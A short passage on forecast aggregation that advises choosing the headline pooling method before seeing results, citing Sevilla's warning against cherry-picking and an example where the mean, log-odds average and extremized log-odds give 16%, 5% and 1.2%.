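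Organizers should choose the headline average before they see the results. Sevilla warns against trying several pooling methods and picking the result one likes best. In the running example, an analyst could report 16%, 5% or 1.2% from the same answers by using the mean, the log-odds average or a log-odds average extremized by a factor of 1.5.
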